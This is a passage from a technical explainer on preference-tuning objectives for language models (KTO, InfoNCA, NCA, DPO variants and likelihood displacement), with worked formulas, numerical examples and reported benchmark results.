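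The definition also covers PPO-Clip, the usual form of the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO. For each token, PPO-Clip multiplies the advantage, an estimate of how much better than usual the token is, by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. It ignores changes in the ratio beyond a fixed limit in the direction that the advantage favours. The ratio is the exponential of a log-ratio, so for a token with a positive advantage the value function is an exponential curve that turns flat at a ceiling. The reference point is zero, which the proof obtains by mixing the new and old models in the proportion that makes the average log-ratio zero. The curve steepens until it reaches the ceiling, so it has little in common with diminishing sensitivity. PPO-Clip still fits the definition, which requires a reference point and a value that never falls as the outcome improves, but not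 loss aversion or an S-shape.

Ethayarajh and colleagues revised these proofs and some of the wording after the paper appeared at a machine-learning conference as *Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* (2024). They state that the theoretical claims and empirical results are unchanged, except for a few added experiments. The definition and proof outlines above follow the revised text.

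### Building the KTO loss

KTO makes three substitutions in the 1992 value function.

The first change replaces the power curve with the logistic function, because the exponent α made training numerically unstable. The slope of z^0.88 is 0.88/z^0.12, which grows without limit as z approaches zero, and every log-ratio is zero when training starts. The logistic function has a finite slope everywhere and the same general shape, bending upwards below the reference point and downwards above it. The value of a log-ratio z becomes σ(β·(z − z0)), where β sets how quickly the curve flattens.

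The logistic curve differs from the 1992 power curve in shape as well as in numerical behaviour. Between a gain of 1 and a gain of 100, the slope of the power curve falls by 42%, while the slope of the logistic curve with β = 0.1 falls by a factor of about 5,500. The power curve is nearly straight and has no upper limit, while the logistic curve soon levels off. KTO therefore gives extreme examples almost no weight because of the logistic function, not because of the measurements of how people value money.

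The second substitution replaces λ with two weights, λ_D for answers labelled desirable and λ_U for answers labelled undesirable. For an undesirable answer, the sign inside the logistic function also flips, so its value rises as the model makes it less likely. Prospect theory applies λ to any outcome below the reference point, whereas KTO assigns its weights by label, so a desirable answer below the reference point still gets λ_D. The two schemes coincide if training ends with all desirable answers above the reference point and all undesirable ones below it. Both weights are 1 by default, so standard KTO has no loss aversion.

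The third substitution supplies the reference point. DPO compares each preferred answer with one rejected answer, but KTO has no second answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume instead that people judge an answer against everything else the model might have written. The distribution Q is then π_θ itself, and the average log-ratio over answers from π_θ is, by definition, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models:

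z0 = KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

The complete loss is the average over labelled answers of

λ_y − v(x, y),

with

v(x, y) = λ_D·σ(β·[log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − z0]) if y is desirable,

v(x, y) = λ_U·σ(β·[z0 − log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]) if y is undesirable.

Here λ_y is whichever of the two weights applies, and it is included only to keep the loss from becoming negative. In terms of the implicit reward, the expression inside the first logistic function is r_θ(x, y) − β·z0. If β = 0.1, z0 = 2 and the log-ratio is 12, this expression equals 1. With λ_D = λ_U = 1, the loss is then 1 − σ(1) ≈ 0.27 for a desirable answer and σ(1) ≈ 0.73 for an undesirable one.

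This choice of z0 also deals with the term β·log Z(x), which prevented DPO from using single answers. For the optimal model π*, the true reward of an answer is r(x, y) = r_θ(x, y) + β·log Z(x). Averaging both sides over answers from π* gives E[r(x, y′)] = β·z0 + β·log Z(x). Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

r(x, y) − E[r(x, y′)] = r_θ(x, y) − β·z0.

The Z(x) terms cancel as they do when two answers are compared, except that the model's average answer replaces the rejected one. In the earlier example with two possible answers, rewards of 2 and 1, and β = 1, the optimal model gives the answers probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60, so the average reward is 1.4. The reference point z0 is about 0.1. Subtracting it from the log-ratios of 0.70 and −0.30 makes answer A a gain of 0.6 and answer B a loss of 0.4. Their rewards differ from the average reward by the same amounts.

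A gain in KTO therefore means that an answer is better than the model's average answer to the same prompt. Even if an annotator labels every available answer to a hard prompt as bad, training cannot push all of the model's answers below their own average.

### Estimating the reference point

Computing z0 exactly would require averaging over all possible answers to each prompt. Even a rough estimate would normally mean generating new answers from the model at every step, which is slow, so KTO estimates z0 from the answers already in the batch.

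Graphics processors usually handle a few examples at a time, called a microbatch, and add up the results of several microbatches before they change the model. Suppose that a microbatch contains m prompts x₁, …, x_m with answers y₁, …, y_m. KTO shifts the answers by one place, so that x₁ goes with y₂, x₂ with y₃, and so on until x_m goes with y₁. It computes the log-ratio of each mismatched answer, takes the average, and replaces the average with zero if it is negative:

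ẑ0 = max(0, (1/m)·Σ_i log(π_θ(y_j|x_i)/π_ref(y_j|x_i))), where y_j is the answer shifted to x_i.

If four mismatched answers have log-ratios of 5, −2, 4 and 1, the estimate is their average, 2. With log-ratios of −5, 2, −4 and 1, the average is −1.5, so the estimate is set to 0. All examples in the microbatch use the same estimate.

Using the matched answers would save a pass through the model, but their log-ratios tend to be unusually high or low, because annotators or dataset builders have often picked them as clear examples of good or bad work and training acts on them directly.

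The estimate is biased because z0 is an average over answers the current model would give to the prompt, while the estimate uses answers written for other prompts. The model would be unlikely, for example, to answer a request for a poem with an explanation of tax law. The model may also learn to make an undesirable answer less likely after any prompt, which makes the estimate too low. A true divergence is never negative, but the average of a few log-ratios can be. Raising negative averages to zero pushes the estimate upwards and makes it less erratic.

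Sharing one z0 across the microbatch also makes the cancellation of Z(x) only approximate, because exact cancellation requires a separate z0 for each prompt. Every prompt in the microbatch gets the same reference point, regardless of how much training has changed the model's behavior on it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the bias with another finding from psychology, that people judge by the examples that come to mind most easily. An annotator's reference point would therefore lean towards recently rated answers, whether or not those answers suited the prompt. This makes a biased reference point plausible, but it gives no reason to expect this particular bias to match the human one.

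Developers can save computation by setting z0 = 0 when supervised fine-tuning has already used the desirable answers and the resulting model serves as the reference. In this common situation, the estimate of z0 soon approaches zero anyway. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider the estimate necessary when there was no such fine-tuning or when it used other data.

The method fails with a microbatch of one, because shifting the answers would pair the prompt with its own answer. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, which documents the implementation in the company's TRL training library, recommends at least four examples per microbatch and warns that the estimate is still poor if each microbatch is small, even when the total batch is large. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a total batch of 8 to 128 examples and used 32 in their experiments.

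### What each example contributes

The slope of the logistic function σ(t) is σ(t)·(1 − σ(t)). The reference model is frozen and KTO treats z0 as a constant, so only log π_θ(y|x) varies with the model's parameters θ. Writing z for the log-ratio minus z0, the gradient of the loss on one example is

d·λ_y·β·σ(βz)·(1 − σ(βz))·∇log π_θ(y|x),

where d is −1 for a desirable answer and +1 for an undesirable one. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so it always makes desirable answers more likely and undesirable ones less likely. The factor σ(βz)·(1 − σ(βz)) determines how strongly. For β = 0.1 and z0 = 2 it takes these values:

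| Log-ratio | β·(log-ratio − z0) | σ | σ·(1 − σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −8 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| −48 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Under KTO, an answer at the reference point has the most influence. One with a log-ratio of −48 has about a thirtieth as much as one with a log-ratio of 12. The weight depends only on the distance from the reference point, so a desirable answer at −48, which the model has got badly wrong, counts as little as one at 52, which needs no further work. DPO instead gives a pair a weight of 0.007 when the implicit rewards differ by 5 in the right direction and 0.993 when they differ by 5 in the wrong direction. Giving little weight to badly misjudged examples may help KTO if their labels are wrong, and hurt it if the labels are correct but the examples are hard to learn.

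These log-ratios are less extreme than they look, because they are sums over all the tokens of an answer. In an answer of a hundred tokens, a log-ratio of −48 means that each token has become about 38% less likely on average. In an answer of five hundred tokens, a drop of about 9% per token gives the same log-ratio. KTO sets the factor l(y) in the HALO definition to 1 and so does not correct for length. A long answer therefore reaches the flat part of the curve with a smaller change per token than a short one.

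KTO does not backpropagate through z0. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that this makes training more stable, and they say the reference point only controls how saturated the loss is. The formula for undesirable answers suggests one possible source of the instability. The loss on these answers falls when z0 rises, so a gradient through z0 would push the model to make the mismatched answers in the batch more likely, even though no one has labelled them as good answers to those prompts.

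*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* argues that a model which raises the probability of a desirable answer by changing its behaviour across the board will also raise z0 and so gain nothing, which forces it to learn what specifically makes the answer desirable. This is true of the value of the loss, which stays the same if the log-ratio and z0 rise together. But because z0 is treated as a constant, the gradient contains no term that pulls it back down. If z0 rises from 2 to 12 while a desirable answer stays at a log-ratio of 12, the factor for that answer goes from 0.20 to 0.25, and training pushes it up slightly harder than before. For an undesirable answer at −8, the same rise reduces the factor from 0.20 to about 0.10. The reference point therefore redistributes influence among the examples, and the restraint on drift comes mainly from the flattening of the curve.

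### Choosing β, the learning rate and the weights

In DPO, β comes from the penalty for drifting from the reference model. In KTO, it comes from the value function, where Ethayarajh and colleagues describe it as the degree of risk aversion because a larger β bends the curve more sharply on both sides. In both methods, a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model. The factor σ·(1 − σ) falls to half its maximum when the log-ratio is about 1.76/β from the reference point. This distance is 176 at β = 0.01, 18 at β = 0.1 and 3.5 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.5, then, an answer soon stops affecting training as its log-ratio moves away from the reference point.

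Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend β = 0.1 in most cases. They suggest values from 0.01 to 0.1 for a model already fine-tuned on the same data, and from 0.1 to 0.5 for a reference model that is already very good and should not change much. In their tests on a dataset of rated answers, they settled on 0.05 for Llama-3 8B after supervised fine-tuning and 0.25 for the version its developers had tuned to follow instructions.

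The learning rate, which scales the size of every update, affects the results more than any other setting. Ethayarajh and colleagues find that KTO usually needs between two and ten times the rate that suits DPO, because its rewards, measured from the reference point, tend to be smaller. They recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶ for models of about 8 billion parameters, against a usual 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO. (Most of their published comparisons nevertheless use DPO's rate for every method, to keep the conditions equal.)

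Hugging Face recommends a lower learning rate, at most 1 × 10⁻⁶ for most models at β = 0.1, which is a fifth of what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend. It also advises lowering the rate as β decreases, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues kept 5 × 10⁻⁶ at β = 0.05. They base their figure on published tests with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, though the tests cover only a few models and one dataset. Hugging Face's documentation gives no results for its limit. It also advises against any rate outside the range from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶, so the starting point that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend is at the top of that range.

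If the implicit rewards of desirable and undesirable answers both fall during training, the learning rate is too high. Ideally, only the rewards of undesirable answers fall, while those of desirable answers rise or stay level. If the reference model is already good, the rewards of desirable answers may stay level even when training is working.

The weights λ_D and λ_U mostly serve to correct for unequal numbers of labels. With n_D desirable and n_U undesirable answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that

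1 ≤ (λ_D·n_D)/(λ_U·n_U) ≤ 1.5.

If there are ten undesirable answers for every desirable one and λ_U = 1, then λ_D should be between 10 and 15. Without this correction, the undesirable answers would have about ten times the total influence of the desirable ones, and training would mostly make answers less likely.

The range comes from trial and error. On a mixture of three preference datasets with some answers removed, a ratio of 4:3 worked best whichever label was in the minority. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers, 1:1 worked best. Hugging Face recommends a slightly narrower range, from 1:1 to 4:3.

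The recommended range counts good answers at least as heavily as bad ones, even though the method is named after Kahneman and Tversky. With equal numbers of labels, their median loss aversion of 2.25 would put the ratio at 1/2.25 ≈ 0.44, so bad answers would count more than twice as much as good ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that most benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones. They expect a ratio below 1 to work better for tasks where the worst answers matter most, such as preventing toxic output.

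## How do noise-contrastive objectives work, and do they keep preferred answers likely?

KTO avoids computing Z(x) by measuring each answer against the model's average answer. Chen and colleagues instead treat preference tuning as a problem of classifying where an answer came from. One of their two losses, InfoNCA, contains DPO as a special case and, like DPO, often makes the preferred answers less likely during training. They designed the other, NCA, to prevent this.

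### Learning a distribution by classification

Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), which Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen introduced, learns an unknown distribution by comparing its samples with samples from a known one, the noise. Suppose that half of the examples come from the unknown distribution p and half from the noise distribution q. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an example u came from p is

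p(u)/(p(u) + q(u)) = σ(log(p(u)/q(u))).

With enough data and capacity, a classifier trained to tell the two sources apart will learn this probability, and p can then be calculated because q is known. Suppose p gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the noise distribution q gives each 0.5. The classifier learns that the first outcome came from p with probability 0.8/1.3 ≈ 0.62, or odds of 1.6. Multiplying these odds by 0.5 recovers 0.8. For the second outcome, the odds are 0.4, and multiplying by 0.5 recovers 0.2.

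The two results sum to 1, although training did not force them to. A model whose values were all double the correct ones would get the odds wrong, so the classifier also has to learn the correct scale. This makes NCE useful when a normalising constant such as Z(x) is impractical to compute. An early application was Word2Vec, a method for representing words as vectors.

InfoNCE, which Aaron van den Oord, Yazhe Li and Oriol Vinyals introduced in 2018, compares several candidates at once. One of K examples comes from p and the rest from q, and a classifier is trained to identify the one from p. The correct probability that a given candidate is the one from p is its ratio p/q divided by the sum of all K ratios. Any factor common to all the ratios cancels, so InfoNCE learns them only up to a constant factor.

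### Several answers at once: InfoNCA

Chen and colleagues use the reference model as the noise. The unknown distribution is the optimal model π* derived earlier, here called the ideal model:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x).

Here r is a known score, such as a rating from 0 to 10, and α (written as β in earlier formulas) sets how strongly drift is penalized. In InfoNCA and NCA, β only scales the implicit reward and can differ from α.

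Imagine K answers to one prompt, one from the ideal model and the others from the reference model. If answer i is the ideal one, the probability of the whole set is π*(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x) times the product of all K reference probabilities. That product is the same for every i, and so is the factor 1/Z(x) inside the ratio. Both cancel, and the probability that answer i came from the ideal model is

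w_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α).

(The main text of the paper omits α from this formula, but the proof includes it.) The model in training makes the same calculation with its implicit rewards:

q_i = exp(r_θ(x, y_i)) / Σ_j exp(r_θ(x, y_j)).

The InfoNCA loss is −Σ_i w_i·log q_i, the usual loss for a classifier with K categories, but with the weights w_i as soft labels instead of a single correct category. Training doesn't require samples from the ideal model, because an average over its answers equals a weighted average over the reference model's answers, with weights exp(r/α)/Z(x). InfoNCA estimates Z(x) as the average of exp(r_j/α) over the K available answers.

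Suppose that four answers score 9, 7, 6 and 2, and α = 1. The soft labels are about 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.001. Before training, every q_i is ¼ and the loss is log 4 ≈ 1.39. It is lowest when each q_i equals w_i, which requires

r_θ(x, y) = r(x, y)/α + C(x)

for some C(x) that is the same for all answers to the prompt. The implicit rewards must then differ by 2, 1 and 4, just as the scores do, but they can all be high or all be low. The loss at this point is about 0.53, the entropy of the soft labels, and not 0 as Chen and colleagues write.

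Lowering α concentrates the weight on the best answer. In the limit α → 0 with two answers, the preferred one has weight 1 and the loss becomes

−log[exp(r_θ(x, y_w)) / (exp(r_θ(x, y_w)) + exp(r_θ(x, y_l)))] = −log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l)),

which is the DPO loss. DPO therefore has a second derivation that assumes nothing about how people choose. The logistic formula remains, though. For two answers and any α, w₁ = σ((r₁ − r₂)/α), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with scores r/α. Here it gives the probability that an answer came from the ideal model, not that a person prefers it.

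In practice InfoNCA is closer to DPO than the example suggests. Chen and colleagues used a default α of 0.01 in their experiments. With scores from 0 to 10, a one-point lead multiplies an answer's weight by e¹⁰⁰. Even if the scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the same lead would multiply the weight by about 22,000. Unless the top scores are tied or very close, the best answer gets practically all the weight, and training uses the scores for little more than identifying that answer. The target for the difference in implicit rewards is still finite, but it is 100 for a one-point lead on the original scale.

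The default β was also 0.01, which moves the optimum further from π_ref. Since r_θ is β times the log-ratio, the optimal model is proportional to π_ref·exp(r/(αβ)), which equals π* only when β = 1. With α and β both at 0.01, the effective penalty coefficient on drift from π_ref is 0.0001. A single pass through the data stops far short of this optimum.

### One answer at a time: NCA

NCA applies the original form of NCE. Imagine a single answer that came from the ideal model or the reference model with equal probability. The probability that it came from the ideal model is

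π*(y|x)/(π*(y|x) + π_ref(y|x)) = σ(r(x, y)/α − log Z(x)).

With only one answer there is nothing to cancel Z(x), so NCA makes it part of what the implicit reward must learn. The target becomes r_θ(x, y) = r(x, y)/α − log Z(x), with no free constant. For K scored answers the loss is

−Σ_i [w_i·log σ(r_θ(x, y_i)) + (1/K)·log σ(−r_θ(x, y_i))].

The first term raises an answer's implicit reward and the second lowers it. The net upward push on answer i is w_i·σ(−r_θ) − (1/K)·σ(r_θ). At the start r_θ is zero, so both logistic factors are ½ and the push is positive only if w_i exceeds 1/K. The two forces balance at r_θ = log(K·w_i). The four answers in the example then behave as follows:

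| Score | Soft label w | First push, InfoNCA | First push, NCA | Final r_θ, NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.843 | +0.593 | +0.297 | 1.22 |
| 7 | 0.114 | −0.136 | −0.068 | −0.78 |
| 6 | 0.042 | −0.208 | −0.104 | −1.78 |
| 2 | 0.001 | −0.249 | −0.125 | −5.78 |

The first pushes under NCA are exactly half as large as those under InfoNCA, so the two losses start in the same direction. The final NCA rewards also differ by 2, 1 and 4, but NCA, unlike InfoNCA, fixes their overall level. Only the best answer has a weight above ¼ and rises, even though an answer rated 7 out of 10 may be good. At α = 3.33, the largest value Chen and colleagues tried, the answer rated 7 would have a weight of 0.26 and would also rise slightly.

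Chen and colleagues say that NCA optimises absolute values, but this refers to an answer's likelihood, not its quality. Adding the same number to all four scores leaves the weights unchanged, so NCA treats four poor answers just as it treats four good ones. The best answer's final reward is never negative, because the largest of K weights is at least 1/K. No weight exceeds 1, so with four answers the final reward is at most log 4 ≈ 1.39, even if the best answer is much better than the others.

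The derivation of the target also assumes that the reference model wrote the answers. Otherwise, the average of exp(r/α) does not estimate Z(x). Chen and colleagues used UltraFeedback, whose answers came from various other models. If those models write better answers than the reference model, the estimate is too high and every NCA target is too low. InfoNCA does not have this problem, because its optimum does not fix the overall level of the answers' likelihoods.

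The proof that NCA reaches the ideal model also requires β = 1. In the earlier example with two possible answers, the ideal log-ratios were 0.70 and −0.30, and NCA's targets for the implicit rewards are the same numbers. At β = 0.1, meeting those targets would require log-ratios of 7.0 and −3.0, and answer A would need a probability of about 230, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Real answers have such small probabilities that this limit seldom matters for any one of them.

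For preference pairs, with K = 2 and α → 0, the NCA loss becomes

−log σ(r_θ(x, y_w)) − ½·log σ(−r_θ(x, y_w)) − ½·log σ(−r_θ(x, y_l)).

The upward force on the preferred answer has weight 1 and the downward force has weight ½. They balance when exp(r_θ) = 2, so the preferred answer's implicit reward settles at log 2 ≈ 0.69 if nothing else constrains it. At β = 0.1, this is a log-ratio of 6.9, which makes the answer 1,024 times as likely as before. Over a hundred tokens, that is an increase of about 7% per token. At β = 0.01, each of the hundred tokens would have to become twice as likely. This is impossible for tokens that already have a probability above ½, so NCA keeps pushing answers that contain them upwards throughout training. The rejected answer has only a downward force, which fades as the answer becomes less likely.

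### Relative and absolute losses

Lowering both implicit rewards by 5 changes neither the DPO loss nor the forces on the two answers, but it changes both under NCA:

| r_θ of preferred and rejected answer | DPO loss | DPO push (preferred, rejected) | NCA loss | NCA push (preferred, rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, −0.30 | 0.31 | +0.27, −0.27 | 1.23 | 0.00, −0.21 |
| −4.30, −5.30 | 0.31 | +0.27, −0.27 | 4.32 | +0.98, −0.002 |

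Since DPO always pushes the preferred answer up, it may seem odd that the answer can fall at all. The reason is that both answers depend on the same parameters, so lowering one often lowers the other. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and let u and v be the sizes of the upward push on the preferred answer and the downward push on the rejected one. A small training step changes log π_θ(y_w|x) in proportion to

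u·|g_w|² − v·⟨g_w, g_l⟩.

In DPO, u always equals v, so the preferred answer loses probability whenever the overlap ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ exceeds |g_w|², which is more likely when the answers are alike. NCA can't rule out such a loss, but it corrects one that has begun. Suppose the overlap is 1.2 times |g_w|². DPO then lowers the preferred answer's probability at every step. NCA's first steps lower it too, because u and v both start at ¼. But u grows as the preferred answer's probability falls, and v shrinks as the rejected answer's falls. By the time their implicit rewards have reached −0.1 and −0.3, u is 0.29 and v is 0.21, and the preferred answer's probability is already rising again.

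KTO also judges each answer separately, but it lacks this correction for large falls in an answer's likelihood. At β = 0.1, a desirable answer with a log-ratio of −48 has almost no influence on KTO training. Under NCA for pairs, the same answer has an implicit reward of −4.8 and an upward push of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1.

In the training runs of Chen and colleagues, the likelihood of preferred answers fell under DPO and rose under NCA. With scored answers, it likewise fell under InfoNCA and rose under NCA. In a few selected samples, the NCA model's answers also stayed closer to the data. For a prompt about a photo of a crosswalk, the NCA model repeated the dataset's preferred answer almost word for word, while the DPO model gave a longer paraphrase. This fits the mathematics, because a loss that keeps the recorded answers likely encourages the model to imitate them.

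NCA also kept the model slightly closer to the reference model. After training on UltraFeedback, the divergence between the two was 0.39 with NCA, 0.47 with InfoNCA and 0.53 with DPO. Including the reference model in r_θ had a much larger effect. When Chen and colleagues replaced the log-ratio with log π_θ alone, the divergence rose to 3.32 for NCA and 4.39 for InfoNCA.

### Where the lost probability goes

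In 2024, several groups reported that the likelihood of preferred answers can fall during DPO training. Arka Pal and colleagues proposed an early remedy, DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty term to the DPO loss. They linked the problem to pairs that differ by only a few edits. Other researchers attributed it to limited model capacity, long answers or the fine-tuning that precedes DPO.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that the preferred answer's probability can fall without any of these factors. They named the fall likelihood displacement and reproduced it with one prompt and single-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. In Llama-3-8B, DPO training to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, but the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase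 "yes". Razin and colleagues call such cases benign. In OLMo-1B, training to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and sharply raised that of "Yes". They call this catastrophic because the probability moved to an answer with the opposite meaning.

In their explanation, a language model scores each token by taking the inner product of the hidden embedding, a vector that summarises the text so far, with a fixed vector for that token. Training on a pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. The subtraction cancels what the two vectors share, and the remainder may point in an unexpected direction.

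A simplified example places words on one dimension from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at +3. The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, so training moves the hidden embedding towards agreement. A step of size ε changes the scores of "Never", "No" and "Yes" by −3ε, −2ε and +3ε. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" becomes more likely relative to both.

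For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the CHES score. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the hidden embeddings that the model produces while processing each answer. The score is

⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − |H_w|²,

which has the same form as the condition for a fall under DPO, with embeddings in place of gradients. They divided UltraFeedback by this score, trained models on sets of 512 pairs at five levels, and found that a higher level always meant a larger drop in the likelihood of preferred answers. At low levels the preferred answers became more likely. Edit distance, the measure that Pal and colleagues had suggested, did not predict the drop.

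The most serious case involved training models to refuse unsafe prompts. Razin and colleagues had two models each generate two answers to every prompt, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. The models were already fairly cautious, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, and the researchers used a reward model to choose the preferred one. DPO training on these pairs was meant only to teach refusal, but it reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, because the pairs of similar refusals moved probability from refusing to complying.

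Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, raised refusal rates instead. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term for the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less than filtering did. The filter has to discard most of the pairs, because refusal rates dropped again when Razin and colleagues kept more than about 15% of them. They tested DPO and IPO, and left open whether KTO has the same weakness. NCA would also push down one of the two refusals, but it would push the other up harder if that answer became less likely.

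The drop in an answer's likelihood can also be spread very unevenly across its tokens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of the drop to a few outlier tokens. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so if one token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.0005, the total falls by 6.9 even if the other tokens' probabilities don't change. Under DPO, a regularisation term aimed at such tokens kept the likelihood of preferred answers roughly constant.

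### What the DPO loss permits

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the drift penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence sums a contribution from every possible answer. If training multiplies an answer's probability by t, that answer contributes π_ref(y|x)·t·log t, which is negative for any t between 0 and 1 and lowest at t = 1/e ≈ 0.37. The total is never negative, because probability taken from some answers must go to others.

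Pipano and colleagues prove that the same DPO loss also follows from an objective that includes only the answers in the dataset. Making those answers less likely can reduce this objective's penalty, and the objective leaves out the answers that become more likely instead. At the optimum, every answer in the dataset has at most 37% of its original probability, provided that some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. This condition nearly always holds when the dataset has two answers per prompt.

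Their alternative, SquaredPO, replaces t·log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. In the loss, (log t)/t then replaces the log-ratio log t. For an answer at a tenth of its original probability, this term is ten times log t, as if β were ten times larger, which strengthens the force against a further fall. Because (log t)/t is highest at t = e, raising a preferred answer beyond about 2.7 times its original probability increases the loss. SquaredPO therefore gives the preferred answer a finite target, as NCA does, although it still compares two answers.

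In tests on summaries of Reddit posts, preferred answers became less likely under both DPO and SquaredPO, but much less so under SquaredPO. Of the preferred answers that became less likely in the first pass through the data, 99.6% became less likely again in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. The remaining decline is consistent with the proof, which covers a necessary but not sufficient condition for preventing displacement.

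### Does the fall do harm?

A fall in the likelihood of preferred answers often does no visible harm. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved many general assistants and infer that the fall is often benign in that setting. After one pass through the summarisation data, DPO had already made preferred answers less likely, yet it scored almost the same as SquaredPO on general benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, Pipano and colleagues measured length-controlled win rates of 29.6% for DPO and 29.2% for SquaredPO.

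Further training changed this. GPT-4 judged summaries by each model against those of the model before training:

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Quality and likelihood fell together under DPO, but the experiment does not prove that one decline caused the other, because longer training also moves the model further from the reference model in other ways. SquaredPO barely improved on the original model at any point, and its advantage was that it did not deteriorate. The experiment used settings that Pipano and colleagues had chosen for DPO.

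*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct test by raising the likelihood of preferred answers by a controlled amount. It multiplies the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor f below 1, so the loss becomes −log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − f·r_θ(x, y_l)). The loss then depends slightly on the level of the two rewards as well as their difference. At f = 0.95, rewards of 0.70 and −0.30 give a margin of 0.99, while −4.30 and −5.30 give 0.74. The factor also weakens the push on the rejected answer, which pulls the preferred answer down less when the two answers' gradients have a positive inner product, as they did in 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs. However, the margin between the answers shrinks. With f = 1.05, Llama 3 8B soon produced unreadable text.

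The gain in likelihood was large. On preferred answers from the test data, the perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is choosing) was 4.5 at f = 0.95 and 19.0 for DPO, so DPO made the average token about four times less likely. Yet DPO-Shift at f = 0.95 did no better on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions that a judge model scores from 1 to 10:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
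|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |

The lowest value of f keeps preferred answers most likely but gives the worst scores, because the model then learns too little from the contrast with rejected answers. Some other settings beat DPO, especially those that changed f gradually during training. Yang and colleagues also report that a judge preferred DPO-Shift's answers in direct comparisons. However, the judge saw the dataset's preferred answer and had to consider how close each reply came to it, which favours a method designed to stay near those answers.

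*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) gives the preferred answer its own loss term, −λ·log π_θ(y_w|x), which always pushes its likelihood up. A second term keeps the tokens of rejected answers from becoming extremely unlikely, since these answers often contain correct grammar and partly correct reasoning. A third term separates the two answers, but only up to a fixed margin. On Gemma3-4B, SLIME scored 6.15 on MT-Bench and DPO scored 5.15. Without the term for preferred answers, SLIME's score fell to 5.21, the largest drop from removing any single part. The term clearly helped, but it amounts to additional supervised fine-tuning, which may improve answers for reasons other than raising their likelihood. The paper reports benchmark scores but not likelihoods. The models tested had only 3 to 4 billion parameters, and on Llama3.2-3B, DPO scored higher than SLIME on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard.

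The pattern also appears in models that process both images and text. In *ACPO* (2026), the implicit reward of preferred answers under DPO rose briefly and then declined steadily. A loss that treats preferred and rejected answers asymmetrically kept it stable.

Harm is therefore most likely when the preferred answer is one of few acceptable ones, or when the two answers are similar and the probability they lose can move to answers showing the opposite behaviour. Chen and colleagues expect NCA to help most in mathematics and coding, where the preferred answer is often a correct solution. They suggest DPO for summarisation and role-play, where many other answers may be as good or better. NCA did better than DPO in their reasoning tests, which they attribute to the rising likelihood of preferred answers. Their explanation remains a hypothesis because they did not vary that likelihood separately,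 and NCA also changes how strongly each pair influences training and how far the model moves from the reference model.

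## Can good and bad labels be used without a model of human psychology?

KTO's reference point and S-shaped curve come from a theory of how people value gains and losses, but a loss for good/bad labels can be derived from statistics alone. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) trains a classifier to tell good answers from bad ones. Direct Density Ratio Optimization (DDRO) and its successor, Relative Density Ratio Optimization (RDRO), estimate how common an answer is among good answers compared with bad ones. Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) rearranges the DPO loss so that it works with single answers.

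### A classifier that bounds the DPO loss

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the implicit reward r_θ(x, y) as a classifier's log-odds that an answer is good, so the predicted probability of "good" is σ(r_θ(x, y)). The cross-entropy loss is −log σ(r_θ) for a good answer and −log σ(−r_θ) for a bad one. For a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, the sum of these losses is always greater than the DPO loss.

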